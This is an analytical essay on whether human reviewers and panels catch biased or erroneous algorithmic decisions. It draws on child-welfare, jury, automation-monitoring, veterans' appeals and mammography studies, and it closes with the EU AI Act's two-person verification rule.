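In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared four years of workers' decisions with those the algorithm alone would have produced. The gap between the rates at which the county selected Black and white children for investigation would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, and workers reduced it to 9%. In interviews, the workers said they assessed the family's whole situation and made allowances for the algorithm's limitations.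 The effect on accuracy was less clear.

Nobody knows how large the gap would have been in an unbiased process, so a smaller gap does not prove there was less bias. But the result shows that case review can change group outcomes even if the workers noticed no pattern. If a tool's errors fall more heavily on one group, a person who corrects errors one at a time will help that group most. A reviewer at the agency who overturned 90 of the 120 wrongful refusals would raise group B's approval rate by 4.5 points without knowing that bias had caused the refusals. The agency would not know either, and the AI would keep recommending the same refusals next year.

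The later experiments in hiring and lending gave people much less information. The European professionals saw the same few characteristics that the AI used and heard no caller's account. An agency whose officials learn nothing about an applicant beyond the file the AI reads resembles those experiments more than it resembles Allegheny County. It could improve its chances of catching biased advice by letting officials interview applicants or ask for missing documents, although officials' own biases can also affect how they judge an interview.

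### Showing reviewers the AI's bias

An agency that knows its AI is biased could warn the people who use it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart designed to do this. The chart showed how large the AI's bias was, which ethnic group it harmed and which information contributed to it.

The 48 participants were American adults without relevant expertise, 12 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records in Florida. The researchers had altered the records so that criminal histories and reoffending were the same for each sex and ethnic group. Every participant worked under three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the chart. The simulated AI was right exactly half the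 time, and the figures in the charts came from a random-number generator.

Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The researchers measured bias as the size of the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates, whichever group it favoured, and did the same for men and women. The average gaps fell steeply, and they concluded that the chart had made people fairer.

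The trouble is that participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. A gap measured this way is never negative, so chance alone makes it larger than zero, and fewer decisions leave more room for chance. A completely unbiased person who is right with probability *p*, and who judges *n* candidates from each group, will show an average gap of roughly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

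The last column of the table uses this formula with *p* = 0.6.

| Condition | Decisions | Ethnic gap in accuracy | Sex gap in accuracy | Gap expected from an unbiased person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | 28 points |
| With AI | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 20 points |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

Chance would produce nearly the whole decline. Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but the formula suggests otherwise. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that the chart reduced bias, or that the participants were biased in the first place.

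Some of the other measures do not have this problem. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, which is not a significant difference. They also found the system harder to use with the chart. When asked how biased the AI was and against whom, they answered correctly 65% and 60% of the time. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants worked alone to 63% with the chart. That rise is puzzling because half the candidates had reoffended, and a group that is right in 60% of such cases should be right in more than half of its denials, not 45%.

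A more basic limitation, which a better experiment would not remove, is that a warning of this kind describes a pattern without showing the reviewer which cases are wrong. If the agency told its officials that the AI refuses too many people in group B, they still wouldn't know which 120 of the 920 refusals to overturn. They could lower their threshold for overturning any refusal in group B, but that would also let through more unqualified applicants. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also received a warning about their AI, and they followed its advice just as often as others followed the fair AI's.

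### Green's case against relying on oversight

Some legal scholars and computer scientists think that governments should stop treating human review as a safeguard at all. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The others either emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice or require oversight to be "meaningful". His argument has two parts:

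- These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors and biases, and most research suggests that they can't do so reliably.
- The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use, and they shift the blame for any harm from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who work with it.

Green draws on decades of research on automation bias. People make errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Both have persisted after training and after instructions to verify the system's output. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning is a popular remedy, but it has sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were.

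American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from the advice of risk assessment tools, often to detain someone whom the tool recommended releasing. Several studies that Green cites found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The overrides introduced bias in these cases, so a high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one.

Green acknowledges the exception in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors, but contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. Defenders of oversight can fairly reply that the exception matters more than he allows, because trained staff were making real decisions with information of their own, while many of the discouraging results come from laboratory tasks where participants had no such advantage. But the judges also worked on real cases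 and had more information about the defendants than the score used. Extra information evidently isn't enough if people use it to favour one group.

Green also complains that no policy he examined defines "meaningful" oversight. Later European guidance, from the EDPS, calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. This addresses the missing definition, but it also supports much of Green's argument. To show that its oversight is meaningful under these definitions, an organisation has to show that decisions are better with the reviewer than without, not just that it has appointed someone who can override the AI.

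Others would keep the human reviewer and test whether the review works. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of human control, and warns that oversight without it could make matters worse for the people affected. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the team that ran the American hiring experiment, likewise argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough. In practice, these positions are closer to Green's than his title suggests. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he wants it to publish its evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed human review works, and to obtain public approval. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

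To find out how its reviewers' overrides affect each group, an agency would need to compare the AI's recommendations with the final decisions, group by group. Reading files one at a time would not show this, and an audit of the scores alone would have missed both the judges' harshness and the Allegheny workers' corrections. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's findings, recommends continuous monitoring of AI-assisted outcomes for the same reason, and suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

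## When several judgements cancel a bias and when they do not

An agency that doesn't trust one official to catch biased advice could ask three to judge each file. Whether this helps depends on how similar their biases are. If one official tends to mark group B down and another tends to mark it up, the average of their judgements will usually be fairer than either alone. If all three tend to mark group B down, averaging won't remove the bias.

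### Averaging scores

Suppose officials score each application from 0 to 100 and, on average, give people in group B 6 points less than they deserve. This is the shared bias, b. (It is measured in score points and is unrelated to the agency's six-point gap in approval rates.) Individual scores scatter around that average with a standard deviation, σ, of 12 points. The correlation between two officials' scatter on the same file is ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated apart from the shared bias and 1 if they always make the same error.

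Averaging n scores does nothing to the shared bias, because the average of scores that all tend to be 6 points too low will also tend to be 6 points too low. The scatter does shrink. To get the variance of an average of n errors, we add up n variances (each σ²) and n(n − 1) covariances (each ρσ²) and divide by n². Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error:

$$b^2 + \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

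| Officials averaged | Squared error if ρ = 0 | Squared error if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 |
| 3 | 84 | 132 |
| 12 | 48 | 114 |
| No limit | 36 | 108 |

The last row shows the limit that the agency cannot get below by adding officials. With unrelated errors, this limit is 36, the square of the shared bias. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which is about cancer treatment, illustrates the same problem with three observers who all outline a tumour too small in the same place. The average of their outlines would also be too small.

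With ρ = 0.5, the floor rises by another 72. This increase comes from mistakes the officials share on a particular file, for instance because they all read the same misleading reference. Such mistakes help some applicants and hurt others, so they largely cancel out across thousands of files. The shared 6-point bias always hurts group B, so an audit of group outcomes could detect it but would miss the shared mistakes.

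The scatter also includes the difference between each official's personal bias and the average bias. Suppose three officials mark group B down by 14 points, down by 6 and up by 2. A group B applicant judged by one official could lose as many as 14 points or gain 2, but loses 6 if the panel averages all three scores. Averaging cancels the differences between the officials' biases and leaves their average bias in the result.

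In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) uses the same formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), to calculate how many independent people a panel is equivalent to, where n is the panel's size and ρ is the correlation between members. Three officials with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent people. Twelve evaluators whose training was so similar that their personal biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators. Their random errors still mostly cancel, so the panel is much more consistent than a single member but nearly as biased.

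Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes an interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the same point about insurance. Averaging 12 underwriters' assessments of a risk would eliminate the noise, he said, but "You would be left with bias". He added that Google has at least four people assess each job candidate independently, which cuts the standard deviation of error at least in half. By the formula, four people can cut it by half at most, unless their errors tend to offset each other. If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, they would cut it by only about a fifth.

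### Condorcet's theorem and a shared AI recommendation

Reviewers often vote yes or no instead of giving a score. The best-known result about such votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

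With three voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$M = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three people are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote will be right 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 35% of the time, and adding more people will lower that further.

Keeping reviewers apart is not enough to make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never communicate still tend to be right or wrong together if the same things influenced them. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels, because everyone judges from the same evidence. The agency's officials also see the same AI recommendation.

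Suppose that the AI recommended all 120 biased refusals and that each official, after seeing the recommendation, has a 40% chance of objecting to each one. One official would overturn 48 of the 120 refusals, a panel of three deciding by majority would overturn 42, and a panel of 11 would overturn only 30. The same panels could do very well on the thousands of files where the AI is right, so overall accuracy might improve while the people whom the AI wrongly refused did worse. Officials who are usually right can still be usually wrong about a particular kind of file, and Condorcet's theorem gives no assurance that a majority will do better on those files. In *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002) found something similar in experiments on how people use evidence. Majority rule pooled what individuals knew on some problems but failed to reduce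 their bias on the hardest ones.

An agency could instead build a panel from several AI systems, but these may share even more errors than people do. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three language models from different companies made trading calls on shares. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. At those correlations, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 1.9 to 2.5 for three people.

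The 0.77 does not measure how far the models shared misconceptions, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and even perfect forecasters would make identical errors on a coin toss. He also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to experienced human forecasters after ChatGPT appeared, and found none, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Those forecasters were also free to ignore AI, whereas the agency's officials see its recommendation on every file.

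### Close cases and clear cases

Voting can also make a small bias larger. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed fewer than 30 studies that compared biases in individuals and groups. Group discussion strengthened the bias in some studies, weakened it in others and sometimes made no difference. To find out why, they used the social decision scheme model, which the psychologist J. H. Davis introduced in 1973.

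The model first uses the chance that one person favours each option to calculate how often a randomly chosen group will begin with each possible split of opinion, such as two for refusal and one for approval. It then applies a decision scheme, which gives the probability that each split leads to each final decision. Under simple majority rule, a two-to-one split for refusal always ends in refusal, so for three people the calculation reduces to Condorcet's formula. The table shows the effect of a bias that makes each person more likely to refuse.

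| Type of case | One person's chance of refusing | Three-person majority | Effect of bias on one person | Effect on panel of 3 | Effect on panel of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 50% → 60% | 50% → 64.8% | 10 points | 14.8 points | 25.3 points |
| Clear | 90% → 95% | 97.2% → 99.3% | 5 points | 2.1 points | 0.03 points |

If each reviewer is more likely to choose one option, a panel deciding by majority vote is even more likely to choose it. In a close case, a slight bias determines which option reviewers favour, and the vote amplifies that bias. In a clear case for refusal, nearly every panel refuses with or without the bias, so the bias has little effect. A three-person majority vote amplifies a small bias whenever each person's chance of refusing is between about 21% and 79%.

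This is consistent with the averaging formula, in which extra officials never increase the expected error, because a lone official's random errors sometimes offset the bias and let an applicant pass. Suppose an applicant from group A and one from group B both deserve to pass by 3 points, but officials score group A without bias and group B 6 points too low. With the earlier scatter of 12 points, one official would pass the group A applicant 60% of the time and the group B applicant 40% of the time. If three officials with unrelated random errors average their scores, the figures become 67% and 33%. The average score is more accurate, but the gap in pass rates is wider. If the agency's biased refusals are mostly close cases, as seems likely, a panel that shares the bias could make the problem worse.

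Kerr and colleagues also used the model to reinterpret one of the most encouraging experiments on juries. In 1978, Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller found that mock jurors judged a defendant more harshly when the defence lawyer was obnoxious, but that this bias disappeared after they deliberated. Kaplan attributed this to discussion concentrating on the evidence. Kerr and colleagues pointed out that the evidence was either strong or weak, so majority rule alone would have shrunk the bias. Kaplan then helped to test their explanation in *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan, 1999). The researchers exposed people to prejudicial publicity before a mock trial. Juries were more biased than individual jurors when the case was moderately strong, and less biased when it was extreme.

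Panels don't always follow the majority. If one member can show that a clerk mistyped the applicant's income, the other two will normally give way, so only one member needs to notice the error. A convincing mistake can spread in the same way. Kerr and colleagues describe an experiment by Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins in which four-person groups answered probability questions with a tempting wrong answer. Groups that began with three correct members reached the right answer only 42% of the time. Officials who all believe that people from a certain postcode are unreliable might be just as easy to talk into a wrong decision about someone who lives there.

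Discussion can also stop people from sharing what they know. Sunstein's *Group Judgments* describes how members keep quiet because they assume that earlier speakers know better, or because they fear disapproval. The group may end up more united and more confident without being more accurate. One of his remedies is to have members state their views anonymously before the discussion. At the agency, officials could record a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation or each other's opinions. This would avoid adding a common influence, though it would not remove biases the officials already share.

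### Three reviewers at the agency

The calculations so far concern panels whose members may be biased against group B. A panel without this bias could do much better. In the pay-rise experiment by Jakob and colleagues, single reviewers caught about 75% of faulty decisions and wrongly flagged 16% of sound ones. If three such reviewers judge each refusal and their errors are independent, a majority will catch about 84% and wrongly flag about 7%.

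The agency could also choose a different voting rule. The table compares four rules on the agency's 4,120 refusals, assuming that the agency approves everyone whose refusal the reviewers flag. Without review, 120 of these decisions are wrong.

| Who must object | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty refusals overturned | Sound refusals overturned | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
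| A single reviewer | 75% | 16% | 90 | 640 | 670 |
| Any one of three | 98% | 41% | 118 | 1,640 | 1,642 |
| At least two of three | 84% | 7% | 101 | 280 | 299 |
| All three | 42% | 0.4% | 50 | 16 | 86 |

Majority rule catches more faults than the single reviewer and raises fewer false alarms. It still leaves more wrong decisions than there were at the start, because faulty refusals are so rare. Only the unanimous rule reduces the total, but it leaves 70 of the 120 victims of bias without help. If a wrongful refusal matters ten times as much as a wrongful approval, majority rule is the best of the four. Choosing a voting rule has much the same effect as setting a single reviewer's criterion, but the agency can choose the rule openly instead of leaving it to each official's caution.

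These figures are the best case for reviewers of this quality. If all three always made the same errors, their majority decision would be no better than one reviewer's. The calculation also does not account for the possibility that reviewers may check less carefully when they know a colleague will read the same file.

Like a single reviewer, the panel would not discover the agency's bias by judging one file at a time. Someone would have to count the panel's decisions by group to see that it overturned 17% of the refusals in group B and 7% of those in group A.

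### Who sits on the panel

People with different backgrounds may make different mistakes, and their biases may pull in opposite directions. Some of the best evidence that a panel's membership matters comes from *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010), which studied 712 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. In each trial, the judge and lawyers questioned a pool of about 27 people and removed some before a jury of six was seated. Software picked the pools at random, so the researchers could compare trials with no Black people in the pool to trials with at least one.

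When the jury pool had no Black members, juries convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white ones. When it had at least one, they convicted 71% of Black defendants and 73% of white ones. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain this change, because the pool's make-up was almost unrelated to the charges or the defendant's characteristics.

Votes by Black jurors probably can't explain the whole effect, because only about 40% of the trials with a Black person in the pool had a Black juror. Anwar and colleagues suggest that lawyers who used one of their limited rejections on a Black candidate had fewer left for other people with strong views, which changed the jury even if no Black person served. White jurors may also behave differently on racially mixed juries. The psychologist Samuel Sommers ran mock trials of a Black defendant in which mixed juries deliberated longer and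 discussed more facts than all-white ones. Even before discussion started, white members of the mixed juries were less likely to favour conviction than those on all-white juries. The averaging formula leaves out such effects because it holds each person's judgement fixed, whoever else is on the panel.

The Florida result does not show which juries were right. The researchers could not observe how strong the evidence was, and the gap closed partly because juries convicted more white defendants. Both counties also had few Black residents, so the study offers little evidence about panels with several Black members. Still, it shows that who might sit on a panel can change a group's outcomes by seven to ten percentage points, more than the six-point gap at the invented agency.

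Including a panel member from the disadvantaged group will not necessarily offset a bias against that group. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, the biased AI shifted Italian professionals' decisions against Italian applicants more than it shifted German professionals' decisions. If the agency wants panel members to make different errors, it should also vary what they see. For example, one member could judge the file without the AI's recommendation, and another could interview the applicant.

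### What disagreement reveals

When several people judge the same files separately, an organisation can measure how much they disagree. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit in their book *Noise*. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, an audit at an insurance company found that underwriters' prices for identical policies differed by a median of 55%, and claims adjusters' payouts on identical claims by 43%. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that many organisations have evidence of noise but avoid looking at it, partly because it makes people look bad.

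Panels disagree with each other too. Arbuzov notes that in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An applicant's result can therefore depend heavily on which panel they get, even if no group is at a disadvantage.

A noise audit can also locate the source of the noise. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, demonstrate this on invented data from three reviewers. They measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was 0.48 overall but 0.09 on one question, which suggests that the question was badly designed. At the agency, a low kappa for "good character" would be a reason to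 define the term or drop it.

Some disagreement comes from steady differences between people. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that each person rating research weighed the criteria fairly consistently, but that the judges differed greatly from one another. Its conclusion that "The problem is noise, not bias" is reasonable for the system as a whole, but someone whose work goes to a single judge experiences that judge's consistent preferences as bias. The agency could look for such preferences by checking whether one official scores group B lower, relative to group A, than colleagues do on the same files.

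Good agreement is much harder to interpret, because people with the same bias agree with each other. In the averaging example, the difference between two officials' scores on the same file has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which does not depend on their shared bias, b. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of this difference from 17 points to 12, but it raises the three-person panel's expected squared error from 84 to 132. An agency that chose between these panels by how well their members agreed would pick the worse one. To detect a shared bias, it has to compare the members' judgements with something else, such as known correct answers or their scores for matched files from the other group.

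## Experiments and field evidence on second reviewers

The calculations for three reviewers at the agency assumed that each would check a file as carefully as someone working alone. Engineers make the same assumption about backup parts. If one component fails one time in ten, two independent ones will both fail one time in a hundred. But people know when they have a backup, and they often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. Psychologists call this social loafing.

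A little loafing need not cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a person working alone catches a share *h* of the faults, each member of a pair catches only *k* times that share, and the two miss faults independently. If it's enough for either of them to catch a fault, the pair does better than one person when:

$$1-(1-kh)^2 > h, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad h < \frac{2k-1}{k^2}$$

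If loafing reduces each person's catches by a quarter (*k* = 0.75), a pair does no better than a lone reviewer who would catch 89% or more of the faults. If loafing halves their catches, the pair never does better. A reviewer at the agency who catches 75% of faulty refusals would find 90 of the 120. Two such reviewers would find 113 between them if neither loafed, and 97 if loafing reduced each one's catches by a quarter.

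Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite a calculation by Sagan in which each added person makes individuals about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse.

### Two people watching the same machine

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on research published in a journal in 2000, describes an early test in a flight simulator. In the test, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid prompted them to act, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems.

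Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure. If two people had each missed 31% of the events independently, both would have missed only about 0.6 of the six, and 48 crews of each size should have been enough to detect an improvement that large. We can't tell whether loafing caused this, because Skitka did not measure how closely each person watched, and the co-pilots may have been busy with their sums.

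Training helped more than a second person did. Crews who learned about both types of error beforehand followed 2.6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Neither requiring crews to verify every instruction nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced these errors. None of the training reduced missed events.

To measure effort directly, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people supervise a simulated chemical plant, where they could check the automation's diagnosis by clicking to see the raw data. Out of 144 opportunities, people working alone made a full check 112 times on average. People who thought they shared the job with a partner made 85 full checks each. At least one member of each pair checked on 125 occasions, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

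With only nine pairs, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. Two people who each checked as often as someone working alone, and who skipped checks independently, would have covered about 137 occasions, so loafing seems to have reduced the expected gain by about half. The automation never failed in this experiment, so there were no faults to detect.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that included automation failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only their team's performance to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two members of a team together did no better than one person. Participants who worked with a partner but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

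Individual feedback is the best-supported way to restore the benefit of a second reviewer, because Cymek compared teams that expected it with teams that didn't. A simulator records every failure a person misses, but feedback would be harder to provide at the agency because nobody knows which real refusals are faulty. The agency could mix test files with known answers into the ordinary work and tell each reviewer how many they got right.

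### Checking after a colleague or a robot

In many offices, the second person checks after the first has finished and can see the first person's verdict. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 with a simulated quality check of chemical products. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports that people in second position in that study learned that their partner made hardly any mistakes and checked less and less often. They therefore missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

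The 2023 experiment replaced the human partner with a robot. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Twenty-two worked alone. The other 20 saw the same pictures with red marks where a robot arm had supposedly found defects, though the researchers had chosen the marks in advance. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed five in the last quarter. On average, students who saw the marks found 3.3 of those five, and students working alone found 4.2.

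The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. It is significant on a one-sided test, which checks only for the decline the researchers had predicted, but narrowly misses the usual threshold on a two-sided test. If the effect is real, a manager would also find it hard to spot, even by monitoring how long reviewers spent on each file. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could track where they looked. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, took about the same time and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that the students with the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in.

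Loafing reduced what students added when they checked after the robot, but they still improved on its work. If they kept its correct marks, the robot and student together found about 98% of the 96 defects, while students working alone found about 80%. The agency's officials are in a similar position when they decide after seeing an AI recommendation. A second official would be the third check on the file, after a machine and a colleague who are both usually right.

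Hiding the first verdict should help if people relax because they can see that their partner is nearly always right. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence for individual feedback. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. But people who check together can also distract each other or talk each other out of a correct answer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a verdict.

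The participants were also better at matching information than at analysing and combining it. This matters for the agency because checking an applicant's income against a payslip is matching, while deciding whether an official judged "good character" fairly requires analysis.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals offers evidence from real cases, although its judges made their decisions without AI. Veterans appeal to the Board when the government denies a claim, usually for disability benefits. For years, a team of full-time attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

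Random selection made this a natural experiment. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to compare reviewed decisions with the rest. If the review worked, veterans should have appealed reviewed decisions less often, and the courts should have sent them back less often. The review had no appreciable effect on either outcome. The small share of cases reviewed can't explain this, because the researchers tracked the outcomes of those cases rather than the Board's overall record.

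The likely explanation is that the attorneys had a reason not to object, since every error they recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) reports that the Board counted errors in an extremely deferential way and published accuracy rates of 91–95%. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, nearly three-quarters of those decisions were sent back. That figure exaggerates how many of the passed decisions were faulty, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

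In signal detection terms, the Board had set its reviewers' criterion very high. David Ames, one of the researchers and a former head of the review office, said its attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers.

The study shows that one badly designed review failed, but other second reviews could still work. The Board has continued to check a random sample of drafts and monitors what happens to its decisions in court. But the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Board had not fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors. The invented agency could avoid part of the Board's problem by judging its reviewers on test files and later appeals instead of on how many decisions they pass.

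### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast cancer screening has the best measurements of paired review, because later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes. In the UK, two readers, usually specialist radiologists, assess each scan. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* explains that they read it separately, although the second reader sometimes knows the first one's opinion. If they disagree, other experts can arbitrate.

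If the agency copied this system, a third official would read only the files on which the first two disagreed. If the reviewers were equally good and made independent errors, the results would be the same as for a majority vote of three, because two people who agree already form a majority. At the earlier hit and false-alarm rates, the third official would read about 1,100 of the 4,120 refusals. However, an official who knows that two colleagues disagreed may approach a file differently.

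The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI can do some of the second reader's work. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the second group, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

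The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due (or within two years of a woman's last screening). Some were visible on the scan but both readers missed them, and others grew later.

| Outcome | Two readers | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
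| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers wanted to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI, and they narrowly did. Their best estimate was a rate 12% lower, but the data were compatible with a range from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading also found a larger share of cancers, a statistically significant difference. It therefore did at least about as well as two people, and it reduced the radiologists' workload.

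This suggests that a second opinion need not come from a person, though it doesn't show that a second person is useless, because some women in the AI group still had two human readers. A machine that makes different mistakes from the first reader may add more than a colleague who makes the same ones. At the agency, however, the AI has already given the first opinion, and the officials need to catch its mistakes.

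A larger British trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), will compare the options more directly. It started in November 2026 at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will invite nearly 700,000 women. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* describes three arms: one replaces the second reader with AI, another uses AI to sort the scans, and the third keeps two human readers. The University of Warwick says that a human expert will read every scan in all three arms and that people will make the final decisions.

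### Missed errors and missed bias

Most of the completed studies in this section measured missed errors. None tested whether a second person notices that errors fall more heavily on one group, and two reviewers who share a bias could catch more errors overall without reducing that bias. The studies of circuit boards and trains had no ethnic groups to compare, and the Veterans' Appeals study looked at appeals and remands across all cases. MASAI compared the share of cancers found across ages, breast densities and cancer types, but not across ethnic groups. AI's advantage held across age and breast density.

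EDITH comes closest to filling the gap, because its planned analyses compare accuracy by ethnicity and socioeconomic status, among other characteristics. It may still be too small to detect modest differences. The Swedish figures imply that about 7 in 1,000 women had a cancer found at screening or diagnosed between screenings. At that rate, 660,000 women would have about 4,600 cancers. An ethnic group that made up 5% of the women would have about 230, or fewer than 80 in each arm, and the share found in one arm would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

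An agency could run a smaller test of its own. It could plant faulty and sound refusals from groups A and B, give the same files to single reviewers and to pairs, and count the faulty refusals caught and the sound ones wrongly flagged in each group's files. If pairs caught more faulty refusals than single reviewers did for group A but not for group B, the agency would know that the second reviewer was not protecting group B, which most needed it.

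### The two-person rule for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Differences between ethnic groups matter a great deal in this use of AI. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

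The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it counts as disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the most important uses of the technology, so how much protection people get will depend heavily on national law. Like the Act's other duties for the uses in Annex III, the requirement takes effect in December 2027.

Under the Act's introductory text, the two people may belong to different organisations, one may be the system's operator, and automatic logs of their separate checks could be enough. The word "separately" suggests that each should reach their own judgement, but the Act does not expressly bar the second person from knowing the first one's answer. It also doesn't require individual feedback, so two people could satisfy the rule while each relied on the other.

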